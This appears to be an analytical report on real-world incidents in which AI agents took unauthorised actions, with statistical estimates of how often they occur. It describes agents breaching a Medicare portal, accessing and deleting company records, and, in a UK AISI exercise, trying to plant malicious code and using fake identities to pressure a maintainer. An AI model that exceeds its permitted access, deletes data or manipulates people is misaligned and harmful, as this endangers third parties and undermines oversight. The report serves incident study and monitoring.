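An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a Medicare portal, an Australian government website for health statistics. It retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents released to the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but took another 29 days to email the agency responsible. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it the next day. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime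 Minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

The agent's own access seems to have been brief, so the delay in reporting probably added little to the harm it did directly. But the weakness it found stayed open to anyone else for 88 days. The government called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, though the Prime Minister said OpenAI had taken far too long to report the incident.

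**Anthropic's tests.** Anthropic began its search on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found three incidents by the next day. Most of the delay in finding them therefore came before anyone looked. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. In the most serious case, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model also deleted records, which the July account does not mention. An early estimate of d, the damage per harmful event, can therefore be too low even after someone has found the event.

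OpenAI also discovered the Medicare incident through a review that it began after the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, the other cases might have stayed hidden for longer. The delays in the table are also biased downwards, because they cover only harm that somebody found. Any harm from the same months that is still undiscovered has already gone undetected for longer than most of the cases in the table.

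### Ten runs out of 122

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

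The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. General security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no system designed to monitor the exercise in real time, and says one could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner.

The observed rate is p̂ = 10/122, or 8.2%. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of true rates that are consistent with this count:

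**(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

With n = 122 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval is 4.5% to 14.4%, assuming that AISI found every harmful run and that the runs were independent.

The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages, accounts and other material that later agents found and used. If the 122 runs are only as informative as 61 independent ones, the interval widens to 3.6–17.8%.

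The overall rate and its interval also depend on how many runs each model contributed. Claude Mythos 5 had nine harmful runs out of 43 (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol had one out of 35 (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs combined, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

The interval also doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It told them to solve a difficult hacking exercise and didn't explicitly forbid them to involve real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is under other conditions.

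Impossible tasks can greatly affect the estimate. In OpenAI's evaluation, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Anthropic's figures vary even more with the set-up. Its July search found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. When Anthropic later simulated one of the incidents, with no permitted solution available, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. To learn the rate in ordinary use, an operator would have to audit a random sample of ordinary runs. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 audits that find no harm, or 37,500 if the auditor catches only 80% of the harm.
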